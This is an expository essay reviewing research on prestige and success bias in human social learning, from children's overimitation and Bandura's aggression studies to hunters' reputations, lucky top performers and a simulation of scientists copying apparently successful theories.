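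In *Children infer affiliative and status relations from watching others imitate* (2015), five-year-olds who watched one person imitate another judged the imitator to be lower in status. They also assumed that people imitate those they like. So by the age of five, children use who copies whom as a cue to status, but the experiment did not test whether they then learn from the person with higher status.

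### Copying steps that do nothing

A child gives up very little by choosing a blue drink over a yellow one. Overimitation, which means copying steps that plainly do nothing towards the goal, is a stricter test. For example, an adult slides a bolt on a transparent puzzle box, then takes out a sticker through an opening the bolt does not block. Children often slide the bolt too. Evans (2018) reports that researchers have not observed overimitation in any other species. In the original comparison, by Horner and Whiten (2005), chimpanzees dropped the useless steps when they could see inside the box, but children kept them.

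Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that children copied useless steps on familiar objects even when they rated the steps as irrational, so confusion about how the box works cannot fully explain overimitation. The same researchers found that social influences on overimitation grew between the ages of five and eight. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit. Both children and adults copied the unnecessary steps without knowing they were in an experiment, so a wish to please an experimenter cannot fully explain overimitation either.

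A useless step is a small example of an accompanying trait. If children copy useless steps mainly from high-ranking adults, those adults' useless habits should spread more than other people's. Two experiments on whether children do this had opposite results.

In McGuigan's *The influence of model status on the tendency of young children* (2013), each five-year-old watched one of four adults open a transparent box using both necessary and useless steps. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that two of the adults had high status (the head teacher of the children's school and their class teacher) and two had low status (a researcher who had worked with the children the week before and a complete stranger). The children copied more useless steps from the high-status adults, but status did not affect how often they copied the necessary ones. McGuigan suggests that natural selection favoured copying people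 of high rank because their behaviour is often well suited to local conditions. In pairwise comparisons, however, only the head teacher differed significantly from the two low-status adults.

Chudek, Baron and Birch (2016), in *Unselective Overimitators*, tested 161 children aged two to seven with unfamiliar adults. In one version, bystanders watched one adult carefully and ignored the other. In the other version, one adult said she had won five stickers and the other said she had won none. When asked questions such as who was smarter, the children favoured the adult who had received more attention or more stickers. Yet they copied the useless steps of both adults equally. Older children copied useless steps more than younger ones did, but they were no more selective.

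Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the teachers in McGuigan's experiment not only had more prestige than the other adults but were also more familiar to the children and had authority over them. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results well. Most children see their class teacher every day and the head teacher much less often, so familiarity should have made the class teacher at least as influential as the head teacher. The researcher from the week before was also more familiar than the stranger, yet both were among the adults whom children copied less. Authority fits better, because the head teacher has the most of it. However, although the class teacher did not differ significantly from the low-status adults, this does not show that she had less influence than the head teacher.

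If authority explains the result, the experiment is weak evidence for prestige bias. A head teacher can punish children and tell them what to do, so her rank is closer to dominance than to prestige. Children may also think that a teacher who demonstrates something expects them to repeat all of it. *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* supports this reading, because children in that study were more likely to copy a whole sequence from a knowledgeable teacher than from a naive person. Wood found that children copied more of the useless steps from an adult than from another child, which fits authority and presumed knowledge equally well.

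Researchers could separate the effect of status from those of familiarity and power by introducing a stranger to children as the head teacher of a distant school. If the children copied her useless steps more than those of a stranger without that rank, that would be much better evidence that they respond to status itself.

The 2016 result appears to conflict with Chudek's earlier studies, in which similar bystanders did influence young children. One possible explanation is that the tasks differed. In 2012 the children chose between two alternatives, so copying one woman meant not copying the other, and even a slight preference would show. Children copying useless steps do not have to choose, since they can repeat one adult's pointless tap and the other's as well. Chudek, Baron and Birch propose that overimitation lets children immediately practise behaviour they may rarely see again. If so,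 it would make sense for children to copy first and judge the demonstrator later.

On that account, children would pick up pointless habits from successful and unsuccessful adults alike. The habits of successful people would spread faster only if children saw those people more often, or if children dropped the habits they had learned from unsuccessful people as they grew up. Neither experiment followed the children long enough to show whether they drop those habits.

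### An expert against three other people

Children are much more selective when they cannot tell which method works. Burdett, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?*, tested four- to seven-year-olds visiting Edinburgh Zoo. In their first experiment, 44 children watched one woman get prizes out of three wooden puzzles and another fail at all three. The two women then used different methods on new puzzle boxes. An opaque compartment hid the results, so the children could judge the methods only by the women's past success.

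Across two boxes, 24 children used the successful woman's method both times, 16 used each woman's method once, and 4 used the unsuccessful woman's method both times. Random choices would have produced about 11, 22 and 11. This is clear evidence of a success bias, and the children applied it to methods they had not seen succeed.

The researchers presented the task to half the children as a way to get a prize. For the other half, they tried to turn it into a custom. They removed the prize and said the boxes were for "fepping" or "blicking". They had already used a training box to show these children that there was a right and a wrong way to do such things. In an accompanying video, people gave a thumbs-up and applauded for one way, and gave a thumbs-down and booed for the other. These children copied the successful woman just as often as the first group did, even though her skill at extracting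 prizes was not evidence that she knew the right way to fepp. Burdett and colleagues think the children generalized her expertise from one domain to another.

This seems to contradict what Chudek and colleagues found in 2012, but the tasks in Burdett's study were much more alike. Children in Chudek's study would have had to extend their preference for a model from crayons to drinks, while those in Burdett's had to extend it from one set of puzzles to another with a different description. Burdett and colleagues considered using a real convention, such as table manners, but then they could not have compared the two versions directly. Some children may simply have seen a puzzle and copied the woman who was good at puzzles.

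In the second experiment, 80 children had to choose between the successful woman's method and a different method used by three other women, whose skill was unknown. The successful woman demonstrated hers three times, so that the children saw both methods equally often. Thirty-five children followed her on both boxes, 26 followed the majority on both and 19 switched. If they had chosen at random, about 40 would have switched. Most children therefore had a consistent preference, but they split roughly equally over whom to trust. Again, it made little difference whether they were after a prize or learning to fepp.

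Burdett and colleagues suggest that individual children may have settled strategies, though they acknowledge that two trials are little evidence. They add that the children came from an individualist culture, and that children elsewhere may give more weight to the majority. Evidence of success can outweigh convention. In one experiment they cite, children preferred the method of someone who opened a jar in an odd way, against her neck, to the usual method used by someone who failed. When children were learning the names of objects, Bernard and colleagues found that six-year-olds trusted whoever had been right before, whether that was one person or a group, while four- and five-year-olds went with the majority. Chudek and colleagues' point about language may explain this. The right word for a mushroom is whatever everybody else calls it, but whether it is safe to eat doesn't depend on what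 other people think.

Social norms resemble words in this respect, so prestige may influence them less than it influences techniques. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* gives some support to this idea. Children saw most members of a group open containers in one way and a lone individual do it differently. They copied the majority even though the individual's method was quicker and easier, and it made little difference whether the group responded to that individual with approval, indifference or disapproval. But nobody in the experiment had a record of success, and Burdett's results suggest that some of the children would have copied the lone individual if that person had one.

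### When aggression pays

Decades before the theory of prestige bias, the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues studied behaviour that, unlike the examples so far, could hurt someone. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied how children imitate an aggressive adult. Two years later, the same researchers tested whether children's imitation depends on the outcome of the aggression.

The researchers divided 40 boys and 40 girls from the Stanford University nursery school, with an average age of about four, into four groups. One group watched a five-minute television film in which a man attacked another man verbally and physically in a playroom and won control of him and the room. A second group saw the same aggression, but the attacker was severely punished. In a third group's film, the two men played vigorously but without aggression. The fourth group saw no film. Each child then spent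 20 minutes in a playroom with objects from the film, including a baton, a lasso, dart guns and an inflatable Bobo doll, while a hidden observer recorded which of the attacker's acts the child repeated.

Children imitated the victorious attacker significantly more than the punished one, though many children, especially girls, imitated little in either case. A learner with a success bias would behave like this. But the comparison doesn't show whether victory attracted the children or punishment put them off. That would have required a group that saw the attack with no consequences, but neither control group saw any aggression.

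Bandura's 1965 follow-up compared children who saw an aggressor rewarded, punished, or given no consequence. According to a Texas Wesleyan University textbook, a second adult either called the aggressor a "strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks, or called him a "big bully" and hit him with a rolled-up magazine. EBSCO's research summary reports that children who saw the punishment were less likely to imitate the aggression than children in the other two groups. This suggests that punishment discouraged imitation, but gives no sign that reward encouraged it. If so, these experiments are better evidence that children avoid copying people who are punished than that they prefer to copy people who succeed.

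Another finding from 1965 was that what happened to the aggressor affected whether children performed his acts but not whether they learned them, according to *Albert Bandura*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at El Paso. A child who did not attack the doll in the playroom might still have known how, and might do it later if the incentives changed. This matters for values because punishing one bad example in public may hide what children have learned without removing it.

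The film also shows how success bias can spread harmful conduct that itself causes success. The attacker won through aggression, whereas Bruce's shaved head was incidental to his success. Because the attacker had dominance rather than prestige, a learner with a prestige bias might ignore him, but a learner who copies whoever comes out ahead has no reason to.

Even so, hitting a doll is weak evidence that a child has adopted a value. The doll feels nothing, the room contained the same toys as the film, and children may have been playing a game they had just seen. They could re-enact the attacker's victory and still think him nasty. Chudek, Baron and Birch found that children who thought more highly of one adult still copied both. Neither what children copy nor whom they rate highly is enough by itself to show what they have come to believe is right.

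The evidence from children is therefore good for techniques, moderate for tastes in food and drink, and thin for values. One way to test values would be to adapt Chudek's 2012 design to sharing. Children would see two adults, one who gave away half her stickers and one who kept them all. Bystanders would watch the generous adult in one version and the selfish adult in the other. Researchers would then count how many stickers each child shared in private, both that day and some weeks later, and ask whether it was wrong to keep them all. If children copied the watched adult's behaviour without adopting her values, their sharing would change but their answers would not.

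There is some reason to expect skill to influence the answers too. Burdett and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-year-olds expected a person who had named objects correctly to be more helpful and generous in another task. If children assume that competent people are also good, they might excuse selfishness in an expert that they would condemn in anyone else.

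## How well do success and prestige reveal skill?

In Brand and colleagues' online quiz, participants with high scores knew more of the answers. Outside the laboratory, results and reputations are less reliable signs of skill. A hunter's reputation may come from having powerful friends, and a trader's fortune may come from one lucky bet. Someone who copies them can pick up habits that played no part in their success, or that would ruin most people who tried them.

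### Are prestigious people skilled?

Most of the evidence comes from small communities whose members know each other well. Two studies took place among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who live by farming, fishing, hunting and gathering. Victoria Reyes-García and others (2008) compared men's prestige with their knowledge of medicinal plants. For *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008) had men in one Tsimane village rank photographs of their neighbours. *A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018) compared the reputations of Hadza hunters in Tanzania with their performance in tests of skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi also review two studies from Fiji, Henrich and Henrich's study of food taboos and one by Henrich and Broesch (2011).

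| Study | Measure of prestige | Measure of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes-García and others (Tsimane) | Nominations as an important man because of personal qualities | Questions about 15 medicinal plants | No significant link |
| von Rueden and colleagues (Tsimane) | Photo rankings for respect and for influence in village disputes | Photo rankings for hunting ability | Link with respect but not with influence |
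| Henrich and Henrich (Fiji) | Nominations as a "wise woman" | Nominations as someone who knows most about medicinal plants | Positive link |
| Henrich and Broesch (Fiji) | Perceived success in other fields | Perceived success in fishing, growing yams or medicinal plants | Positive link, weaker for plants |
| Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (Hadza) | Photo rankings for hunting ability | Archery, bow strength, recognising animal calls, eyesight | Link with all but eyesight |

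The Tsimane photo study uses neighbours' rankings of who hunts best as a measure of skill, so it tests whether people respect the men they believe to be good hunters. The Hadza study uses such rankings as a measure of prestige and tests whether those beliefs are accurate. Prestige can lead a learner to skill only if people respect those they believe to be skilled and are right about who is skilled. Only the Hadza study and Reyes-García's tested skill directly.

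Hadza hunters are hard to judge because men hunt alone on 89% of trips, eat some of their catch before they get home, and kill large game on only 1–3% of days. If one hunter averages 12 large kills a year and another averages 8, the worse hunter would still equal or beat the better one in roughly one year out of five by luck alone. The anthropologists Hill and Kintigh calculated that it takes 260 days of records to estimate an Aché hunter's average haul to within 20%, even though the Aché, a people of Paraguay, bring home game on almost half of all days. They doubted that neighbours could separate skill from luck much better than researchers can.

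Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested this with photographs of 72 hunters. Each interviewee ranked the men they had lived with in the past two years from best hunter to worst, and the researchers averaged each man's rank over 67 such lists. Men with better reputations shot more accurately, drew a bow with more force and recognised more of 21 animals from recordings, but they did not have better eyesight. Together with age, these three skills accounted for 44% of the variation in reputation, a large share given that the tests left out stealth, spotting and tracking.

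Interviewees also agreed with each other. When the researchers split the lists at random into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.89. But people who gossip can agree even when they are wrong, and the researchers could not tell whether the interviewees had formed their opinions independently. If 67 people are repeating the opinions of three, a hunter's reputation is based only on what those three saw, so it still reflects much of his luck.

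Reputation was less informative about ordinary hunters. When the researchers removed the 27 men with the best and worst reputations, only bow strength remained a statistically significant predictor of reputation, partly because the sample had shrunk to 40. Still, of the three skills, strength is the one a newcomer could judge fairly well by sight. So reputation may help a young Hadza find an excellent hunter and avoid a very poor one, but it helps him less in choosing among the rest.

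The Hadza interviewees said who hunted well but not whom they admired, so their answers don't show whether a hunting reputation brings respect. The Tsimane rankings do connect reputation with respect, but less securely, because men who respect a neighbour may also overrate his hunting. Even if skill is correlated with reputation and reputation with respect, the correlation between skill and respect can be weaker than either. If the first two correlations were both 0.6 and nothing else connected skill and respect, the third would be only 0.36.

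Status also depends on things other than skill. In the Tsimane village, the best predictor of both respect and influence was social support, such as the number of a man's allies. *The Dynamics of Men's Cooperation and Social Status in a Small-Scale Society* (von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues, 2019) found that men gain status by cooperating with men who rank above them. A learner who follows prestige may therefore find someone who is good at choosing friends, but not necessarily at the skill the learner wants to acquire.

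Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say with confidence whether prestige correlates with skill. This seems a little too cautious for hunting, where the Hadza study compared reputation with actual performance, but right for medicinal plants. The two Fijian studies measured only what people believed about each other's skill, and the one direct test, by Reyes-García's team, found no significant link.

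### When the useful skills change

That test had its own problems. Of the nominations for important men, 72% went to holders of formal positions, 12.5% were for personal qualities, and only 2.5% were for being knowledgeable. The team's first measure of prestige used only the nominations for personal qualities. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that the researchers treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, although the majority can be wrong. UABDivulga's *Young and participative* (2008), the team's own short summary, says instead that they checked answers with local experts. It also describes the link with plant knowledge as weakly supported rather than absent.

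Jiménez and Mesoudi object that asking people to name important men confuses prestige with power. But Tsimane officeholders have little power to coerce, and holding office is not simply a sign of dominance or of prestige. Von Rueden and colleagues describe elected village leaders as mainly representing the village to outsiders, serving short terms, and having little authority at home, and note that they are not always the most respected men.

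The more interesting explanation is that plant knowledge mattered less than it once had. For much of Tsimane history, shamans and older men had the most influence because of their ability to commune with forest spirits and ancestors. Shamans have since nearly disappeared, partly because of missionaries. According to UABDivulga, leadership passed to men with schooling who could deal with outsiders. The researchers therefore tested men on the shaman's expertise when villages were choosing other kinds of leaders.

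*Knowledge and Consumption of Wild Plants* (Reyes-García, Vadez and colleagues, 2005) gives some independent support for this. It compares a remote Tsimane village with one that was closer to a market town and depended less on the forest. People who knew more about plants also used more of them in the remote village but not in the other, where knowing about plants had become partly separate from daily life.

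If this is right, prestige may still have tracked skill despite having no link to plant knowledge, because it may have moved to people with newly useful skills, such as Spanish. But a researcher who finds no link with one skill can always suggest another after the fact, so a better test would name the valued skill in advance. Researchers could measure both plant knowledge and Spanish in remote and accessible villages, and predict that prestige would be linked to plant knowledge in the remote villages and to Spanish in the accessible ones.

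Findings from the village that von Rueden and colleagues studied, about two hours' drive from the market town, suggest that different forms of status respond to change at different speeds. A reputation for producing food predicted respect but not influence over village disputes, while familiarity with the wider society, including fluency in Spanish, predicted influence but not respect. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that respect for hunters may be left over from a time when hunting mattered more. If so, a boy who chooses to learn from respected people will learn skills that mattered more in his grandfather's time than they do now.

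However, von Rueden and colleagues had no comparable data from more traditional villages, so good hunters may never have had much influence over disputes. Jiménez and Mesoudi use the idea to predict that prestigious people should be good at something that matters now or mattered recently, and that only those whose skills matter now should have influence. Since these predictions are based partly on this village, they need to be tested elsewhere.

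Social change also complicates the prediction that older people have more prestige. In Reyes-García's study, people born in the 1970s tended to receive more nominations overall, perhaps because missionaries had trained young men of that generation to be bilingual. Among the Hadza, hunting reputation was highest between ages 40 and 55, which probably reflects physical decline rather than social change. Age should be a better guide where knowledge stays useful for generations and using it does not depend on strength, as with medicinal plants in Fiji.

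### The trouble with copying the top earner

Results depend on risk and luck as well as skill, even though success seems a more direct guide than prestige because a learner who can see results does not have to trust other people's opinions. In a hypothetical group of 100 traders, 80 are cautious and earn 5% a year for certain. The other 20 are gamblers, each with a 10% chance of doubling her money and a 90% chance of losing half of it. A gambler's average return is 0.1 × 100% − 0.9 × 50% = −35%.

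The chance that all 20 gamblers lose in the same year is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of years, the top earner is a gambler. Someone who follows success bias and adopts the strategy of last year's top earner can therefore expect to lose about 30%, whereas someone who copies a trader at random can expect to lose only 3%.

Looking at more people doesn't help. With 20 cautious traders and five gamblers, the top earner would be a gambler only 41% of the time. The proportion of gamblers is the same as in the larger group, but with fewer gamblers, it is less likely that one of them will be very lucky. A villager who compares himself with his neighbours is less exposed to this problem than a newspaper reader who hears about the country's richest investor.

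Longer records do help, but not steadily. If everyone keeps the same strategy and reinvests everything, the chance that a gambler has the best record falls to 18% after two years. After three years it is back up to 43%, because two good years now outweigh one bad one. After ten years it is about 0.3%. (AI systems that learn from high-scoring attempts also have to cope with lucky scores.)

A learner could protect himself by comparing strategies instead of people, as most participants in McElreath and colleagues' experiment seemed to do. He would compare the average return of all the gamblers with that of all the cautious traders. Gambling would look better only if at least eight of the 20 gamblers won in the same year, which would happen about once in 2,400 years.

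This only works if the learner can see the losers. In a typical year, two gamblers double their money and 18 lose half. If 15 of the losers leave the business and nobody talks about them, the five gamblers still visible have an average return of 10%, twice what the cautious traders earn. The learner reasons correctly from what he can see, yet he concludes that he should gamble. Whether unseen failures mislead him depends on how many people fail and how many of them drop out of sight.

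The gambling habit caused the winner's success rather than merely accompanying it, but it is a bad policy for almost everyone who adopts it. So a learner can correctly work out why someone succeeded and still be wrong to copy them. Gambling would make sense if only first place counted. A trader who will lose her job unless she finishes top has good reason to gamble, since a cautious trader comes first only when every gambler loses.

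### When is the best performer not the best person to copy?

The top performer can still be the best person to copy when results depend partly on luck. Suppose everyone's result is the sum of skill and luck, both follow a bell curve, and luck has the same spread for everybody. If someone's result is *d* points above average, their skill is on average *rd* points above average, where *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from skill. If *r* is one half, people who score 20 points above average are, on average, 10 points above average in skill. The top performer is therefore probably less skilled than his result suggests, but his expected skill is still higher than anyone else's.

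The management scholar Jerker Denrell and his colleagues have studied cases in which this reasoning fails. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) examine noise and self-reinforcing success, where doing well early makes it easier to do well later. According to SBYNews' *we should follow those who finish* (2012), a blog post about their work, they describe a game of many rounds in which the most skilled players reliably ended up in the second tier. The players at the very top had often been lucky early on or had taken big risks that paid off. Denrell and Liu advise learning from people whose performance is "high, but not exceptional".

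People with the second-highest score can be more likely to be skilled than those with the highest. In a ten-round game, half of the players are highly skilled and have an 80% chance of succeeding in a round, while the other half have a 50% chance. For half of each group, every round is independent. For the rest, the first round's result repeats in every later round, because early winners get all the later opportunities. About 64% of the players who succeed in all ten rounds are highly skilled, compared with about 96% of those who succeed in nine.

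The reason to copy the second tier is that a single lucky start can produce a perfect score but not a score of exactly nine. A score of nine therefore comes only from players whose skill was tested in ten separate rounds, whereas most perfect scores come from players who needed to succeed only once. The advice is for learners who cannot tell which players benefited from early luck. A learner who could tell would be right to prefer a perfect score in independent rounds to a score of nine.

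Denrell, Liu and Le Mens's *When More Selection is Worse* shows the same kind of reversal without any difference in how much risk people take. In their model, each person's score is their skill plus noise, and the average skill of those who pass a selection test can rise and then fall as the test gets stricter. Suppose half of a population has 10 points of skill and the other half has none. Luck usually adds or subtracts up to five points, but one person in 100, regardless of skill, gets a windfall of 1,000. About 99% of the people who score above five are skilled, but only half of those who score above 100 are, because everyone who scores that high has had a windfall. A learner who copies only people with scores above 100 is therefore no more likely to copy a skilled person than a learner who chooses at random.

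Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a hit product, can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose one product in 100 becomes a hit. An enthusiast who predicts that every product will be a hit never misses one, while a careful forecaster catches 60% of them and raises few false alarms. If there are equal numbers of each, five out of eight people who predicted any given hit will be enthusiasts, who are wrong about the other 99 products.

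Denrell and Fang point out that managers and entrepreneurs who back a lucky prediction with money get promoted, become rich and may appear on magazine covers. Mistaking success for skill then leads to misplaced prestige, as readers who have never seen these people's track records treat the attention they receive as evidence of good judgement. Pooling the readers' opinions does not average out the luck, because they all saw the same famous prediction.

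### Copying apparently successful theories

Scientists may not even be able to tell whether their work has succeeded, because a theory can fit all the available data and still be wrong. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated what happens when scientists in this position copy whichever theories seem to be doing best.

Each simulated community has between 20 and 200 scientists, who study an artificial world with three to eight variables. In some regions of this world the variables are related in regular ways, and everywhere else the measurements are random noise. Each scientist takes samples and builds a theory, which is a small neural network (a program that adjusts its internal connections until its outputs fit the data). Over 300 rounds, scientists exchange data and adopt parts of each other's theories. Those whose theories fit badly are the most likely to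 adopt parts of another theory, and they take them from the scientists whose theories fit best if the success bias is strong, or from scientists chosen almost at random if it is weak.

Louis and Dubova assess each theory in two ways. Its perceived success is how well it fits the data its owner has collected. Its actual success is how well it accounts for a fresh sample from the artificial world, and the scientists never see this sample. Over 2,301 runs with randomly varied settings, communities with a stronger success bias had higher perceived success on average (*r* = .17). Their actual success was, if anything, slightly lower (*r* = −.052). This negative correlation is statistically significant because there were so many runs, but success bias explains only about 0.3% of the variation in average actual success.

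The average combines two large effects in opposite directions. Success bias improved the worst quarter of theories (*r* = .36) and made the best quarter worse (*r* = −.57). The poor theories improved because scientists replaced parts of them with something better. Louis and Dubova give two main reasons why the best theories got worse.

Strong success bias reduced variety. Scientists working on the same phenomena made much more similar predictions, with a typical distance of 5.5 between them, compared with 20.7 where the bias was weak. Once everyone is working on versions of the same theory, nobody is left to find a better one. Even in communities where the most influential scientists did have better theories than their colleagues, the best quarter of theories had a typical error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in communities with no success bias.

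The other reason is overfitting, which means treating accidental features of the data as real patterns. A theory with more components can fit its owner's data more closely this way, so it looks successful and attracts imitators. That success will not be repeated on new data, any more than a gambler's lucky year will. In communities with the most complex theories, a scientist's influence had no reliable relationship to how good her theory was.

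Louis and Dubova also used an optimisation program to search for the social habits that would make theories seem most successful. The search selected strong success bias and the most complex theories allowed. Compared with communities whose habits were set at random, communities with these habits ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. Scientists in such a community would have no reason to change anything, because they could see only their perceived success, which would be high.

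The optimised communities were also very unequal. Their Gini coefficient was 0.69, where 0 means that everyone has the same influence and 1 means that one person has all of it. For citations in five real fields, the coefficient ranged from 0.63 in genetics to 0.80 in astrophysics. Louis and Dubova suggest that real inequality might partly come from scientists pursuing apparent success. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because many other processes make citations unequal, including some that Louis and Dubova mention, such as older papers having had longer to collect citations.

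The simulation has other limits. Everyone in a community follows the same copying strategy, whereas a real field might benefit from a few people who ignore fashion. Each simulated scientist can hold only one theory at a time and reasons only by fitting data. Louis and Dubova acknowledge that the results depend heavily on how the artificial world is built and so may have little application to real science.

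Two features of the design may exaggerate the problem. The simulated scientists judge a theory on the same data they used to build it, which favours overfitted theories. Real scientists can test a theory on data they set aside or in a new experiment, and a success bias based on those results should do less harm. Louis and Dubova also describe actual error as a percentage and perceived error as an absolute amount. If they compared the two without converting them, the size of the gap between perceived and actual success means little. The correlations with success bias are unaffected, because each uses only one of the measures.

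Louis and Dubova left prestige out of their model, but they expect it would make matters worse, since titles and seniority are even noisier signs of a good theory. This may be true of scientists' titles, but the Hadza results suggest it is not true of every reputation, because hunters' reputations reflected real differences in skill even though kills were rare and mostly unobserved. How much a reputation can add depends on whether the people who form it have independent evidence, and scientists who all rely on the same data do not.

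Copying helped players design arrowheads in Mesoudi and O'Brien's experiment because their scores reflected how good their designs were. In the simulation of science, copying still improved the worst theories, but it also spread theories that only looked good.

The traders and the scientists also differ in what a copier gets. A scientist who copies a theory gets the same theory, with the same strengths and faults, so copying makes results more alike. A trader who copies a gambler gets only the habit of gambling, and her results still depend on her own luck. Copying values is more like copying the gambling habit. Someone who imitates a rich man's ruthlessness does not acquire his fortune, and if most ruthless people fail unnoticed, his success is a poor guide to the usual results of ruthlessness.

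## Do people copy traits that have nothing to do with success?

Henrich and Gil-White's theory implies that people will copy even traits that did not contribute to success, such as Big Bruce's shaved head, which did nothing for his hunting. The rich man's ruthlessness, by contrast, may have helped him make his fortune. Discussions of this prediction often run together three claims: that people copy many traits of one demonstrator, that they trust a demonstrator outside the field in which he earned his prestige, and that they adopt traits that harm them.

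Any of these can be true without the others. A boy who copies a footballer's boots, warm-up and free kicks copies many traits, but all of them belong to football. If he copies none of these and only asks the footballer for investment advice, he is trusting the footballer outside his field. A young cyclist who copies a champion's doping may ruin her health, even though she copied only one trait and it helped the champion win.

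### Asking an art expert about geography

Trust outside a demonstrator's field is the easiest of the three to test. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand and colleagues adapted their online quiz to test it. The quiz again had 100 questions, 25 each on geography, art history, languages and weights. Of the 397 people who started, 332 finished.

During the first 60 questions, players who asked for help saw the others' scores on the current topic, and they chose the top scorer about 96% of the time. As before, a player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in this round. For the last 40 questions, the scores were hidden, and players who asked for help had to choose between two other kinds of information.

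| Choice in questions 61–100 | Preferred option | How often players preferred it | Share of questions on which players copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige from the same topic or from another topic | Same topic | 95% | 18% |
| Prestige from all topics or from another topic | All topics | 92% | 14% |
| Prestige from the same topic or from all topics | Same topic | 94% | 20% |
| Prestige from another topic or random ID numbers | Another topic | 89% | 7% |

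The third column converts Brand and colleagues' log-odds into percentages. The estimates are uncertain by several points (the range for the last row is 79% to 95%), but every preference is clear.

Players cared a great deal about which topic prestige came from. For a geography question, they wanted to know who was popular on geography. But they still preferred prestige from another topic to a meaningless number, so prestige had some influence outside its field.

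That influence was small in practice. Players who could see only other-topic prestige or ID numbers answered 93% of the questions themselves and used other-topic prestige on only about 6%. Brand and colleagues ran this condition after analysing the other three, so the low rate of copying could partly reflect a different set of players. Players would also be expected to copy rarely if they doubted that the information was worth much.

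Following prestige from another topic was also reasonable. Players' scores on a topic in the first round correlated at 0.47 to 0.71 with their scores on the same topic in the second. The correlations between different topics were lower, at 0.29 to 0.55, but all were positive, so someone who knew a lot about art usually knew more geography than average. The quiz therefore shows that people will use a weak clue when they have no better one, but not that they follow prestige that has no bearing on the question.

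In geography and language, players may even have been too strict in overwhelmingly choosing same-topic prestige over overall prestige. A player's overall score in the first round predicted later scores in these topics at least as well as the first-round score on the topic itself, probably because it drew on four times as many questions. Players could not have known about these correlations and had to rely on their own sense of which kinds of knowledge are related.

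That sense may be less reliable outside a quiz with clearly labelled topics. Brand and colleagues give the example of someone who knows little about science, thinks of physicists and biologists alike as "scientists", and asks a biologist about physics. This person draws the boundaries of the field differently from a physicist, but his bias is no broader.

### Fishermen who advise on yams

Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, looked for the same kind of trust in villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. In 2006, Fijian interviewers asked villagers to name the best fishers and yam growers and the people who knew most about medicinal plants. Two years later, they asked each villager whom they would go to with questions about fishing, yams or plants. The gap made it unlikely that people were repeating their earlier answers.

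The main analysis covers 65 people in two neighbouring villages. It estimates how much having a good opinion of someone raised a villager's odds of going to that person for advice, allowing for age, sex, schooling, kinship and living close by.

| Advice wanted on | Effect of being thought among the best at the same skill | Effect of being thought among the best at another skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Odds 9.9 times higher (spear fishing) | Odds 2.2 times higher (yam growing) |
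| Yams | Odds 7.3 times higher (yam growing) | Odds 2.4 times higher (spear fishing) |
| Medicinal plants | Odds 25 times higher (plant knowledge) | Odds 2.5 times higher (yam growing) |

A reputation in one skill carries over to another, but it counts for much less than a reputation in the relevant skill. Suppose a villager would otherwise have a 5% chance of asking a certain man about yams. If she thinks he is one of the best spear fishers, the chance rises to about 11%. If she thinks he is one of the best yam growers, it rises to about 28%.

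Prestige in one area also does not always carry over to others. Good fishermen were no more likely than others to be asked about medicinal plants. Schooling carries general prestige on the island, yet villagers were less likely to ask educated people for advice on each of the three subjects. Someone with ten years of schooling was about 30 times less likely to be asked about fishing than an otherwise similar person with none. Henrich and Broesch point out that children in school are not out fishing, so the villagers had good reason to discount this kind of prestige.

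The carry-over between fishing and yams might arise because good fishermen are often decent yam growers too. The 2006 interviews recorded whom people considered the best, so a man known as a decent yam grower would not appear on the yam list. If villagers asked a good fisherman about yams because he was decent at growing them, their choice would look like an effect of his fishing in the analysis.

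Jiménez and Mesoudi object that perceived success is not the same as prestige or measured skill. They are right about prestige, because the interviewers asked who was good at things, not whom people admired. Henrich and Broesch chose fishing and yams because villagers said that a respected member of the community had to master them, but a person can master both without winning much respect.

In the Fijian study, the villagers who seemed to be the best fishermen were largely those who were. Henrich and Broesch's team had weighed more than 1,700 fish over six years, and the villagers' ranking of fishermen had a correlation of 0.84 with measured efficiency. At least for fishing, this weakens the interpretation in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* that the study suggests people commonly copy those who seem successful rather than those who are. Henrich and Broesch had no such measurements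 for yams or plants.

The researchers also acknowledge that they asked people about seeking advice and did not observe anyone learning. A woman who asks a fisherman about yams wants to grow better yams. Her question is evidence that she trusts him outside his main field, but not that she would copy his tattoo or his views on marriage.

### Do people copy many traits at once?

Evidence that people copy many traits from one person is weaker than the theory would suggest. Children copy useless steps, but they do so within a single task. Chudek and colleagues found that children's preference for copying a woman whom others had watched did not extend from crayons to drinks.

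A more limited possibility is that people copy traits in packages. *Cultural linkage* simulates learners who pick someone to copy, in one version favouring people with high overall earnings, and then pick one trait at random. The person being copied displays that trait and any others linked to it, and the learner tries to copy them all. Since learners see only a person's total earnings, they may replace a good trait with a worse one. A boy who learned this way might copy a footballer's free kick along with his habit of touching the grass first, but not his haircut. The simulation assumes that people copy packages, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

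Companies pay actors and athletes to lend their prestige to things they know little about, and between a fifth and a quarter of advertisements in the United States use a celebrity. In 46 experiments published up to 2016, with 10,357 participants in all, some people saw a real celebrity endorse a product, brand or cause, while others saw the same thing endorsed by someone else or by nobody. Averaged over all outcomes, celebrities made almost no difference (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17).

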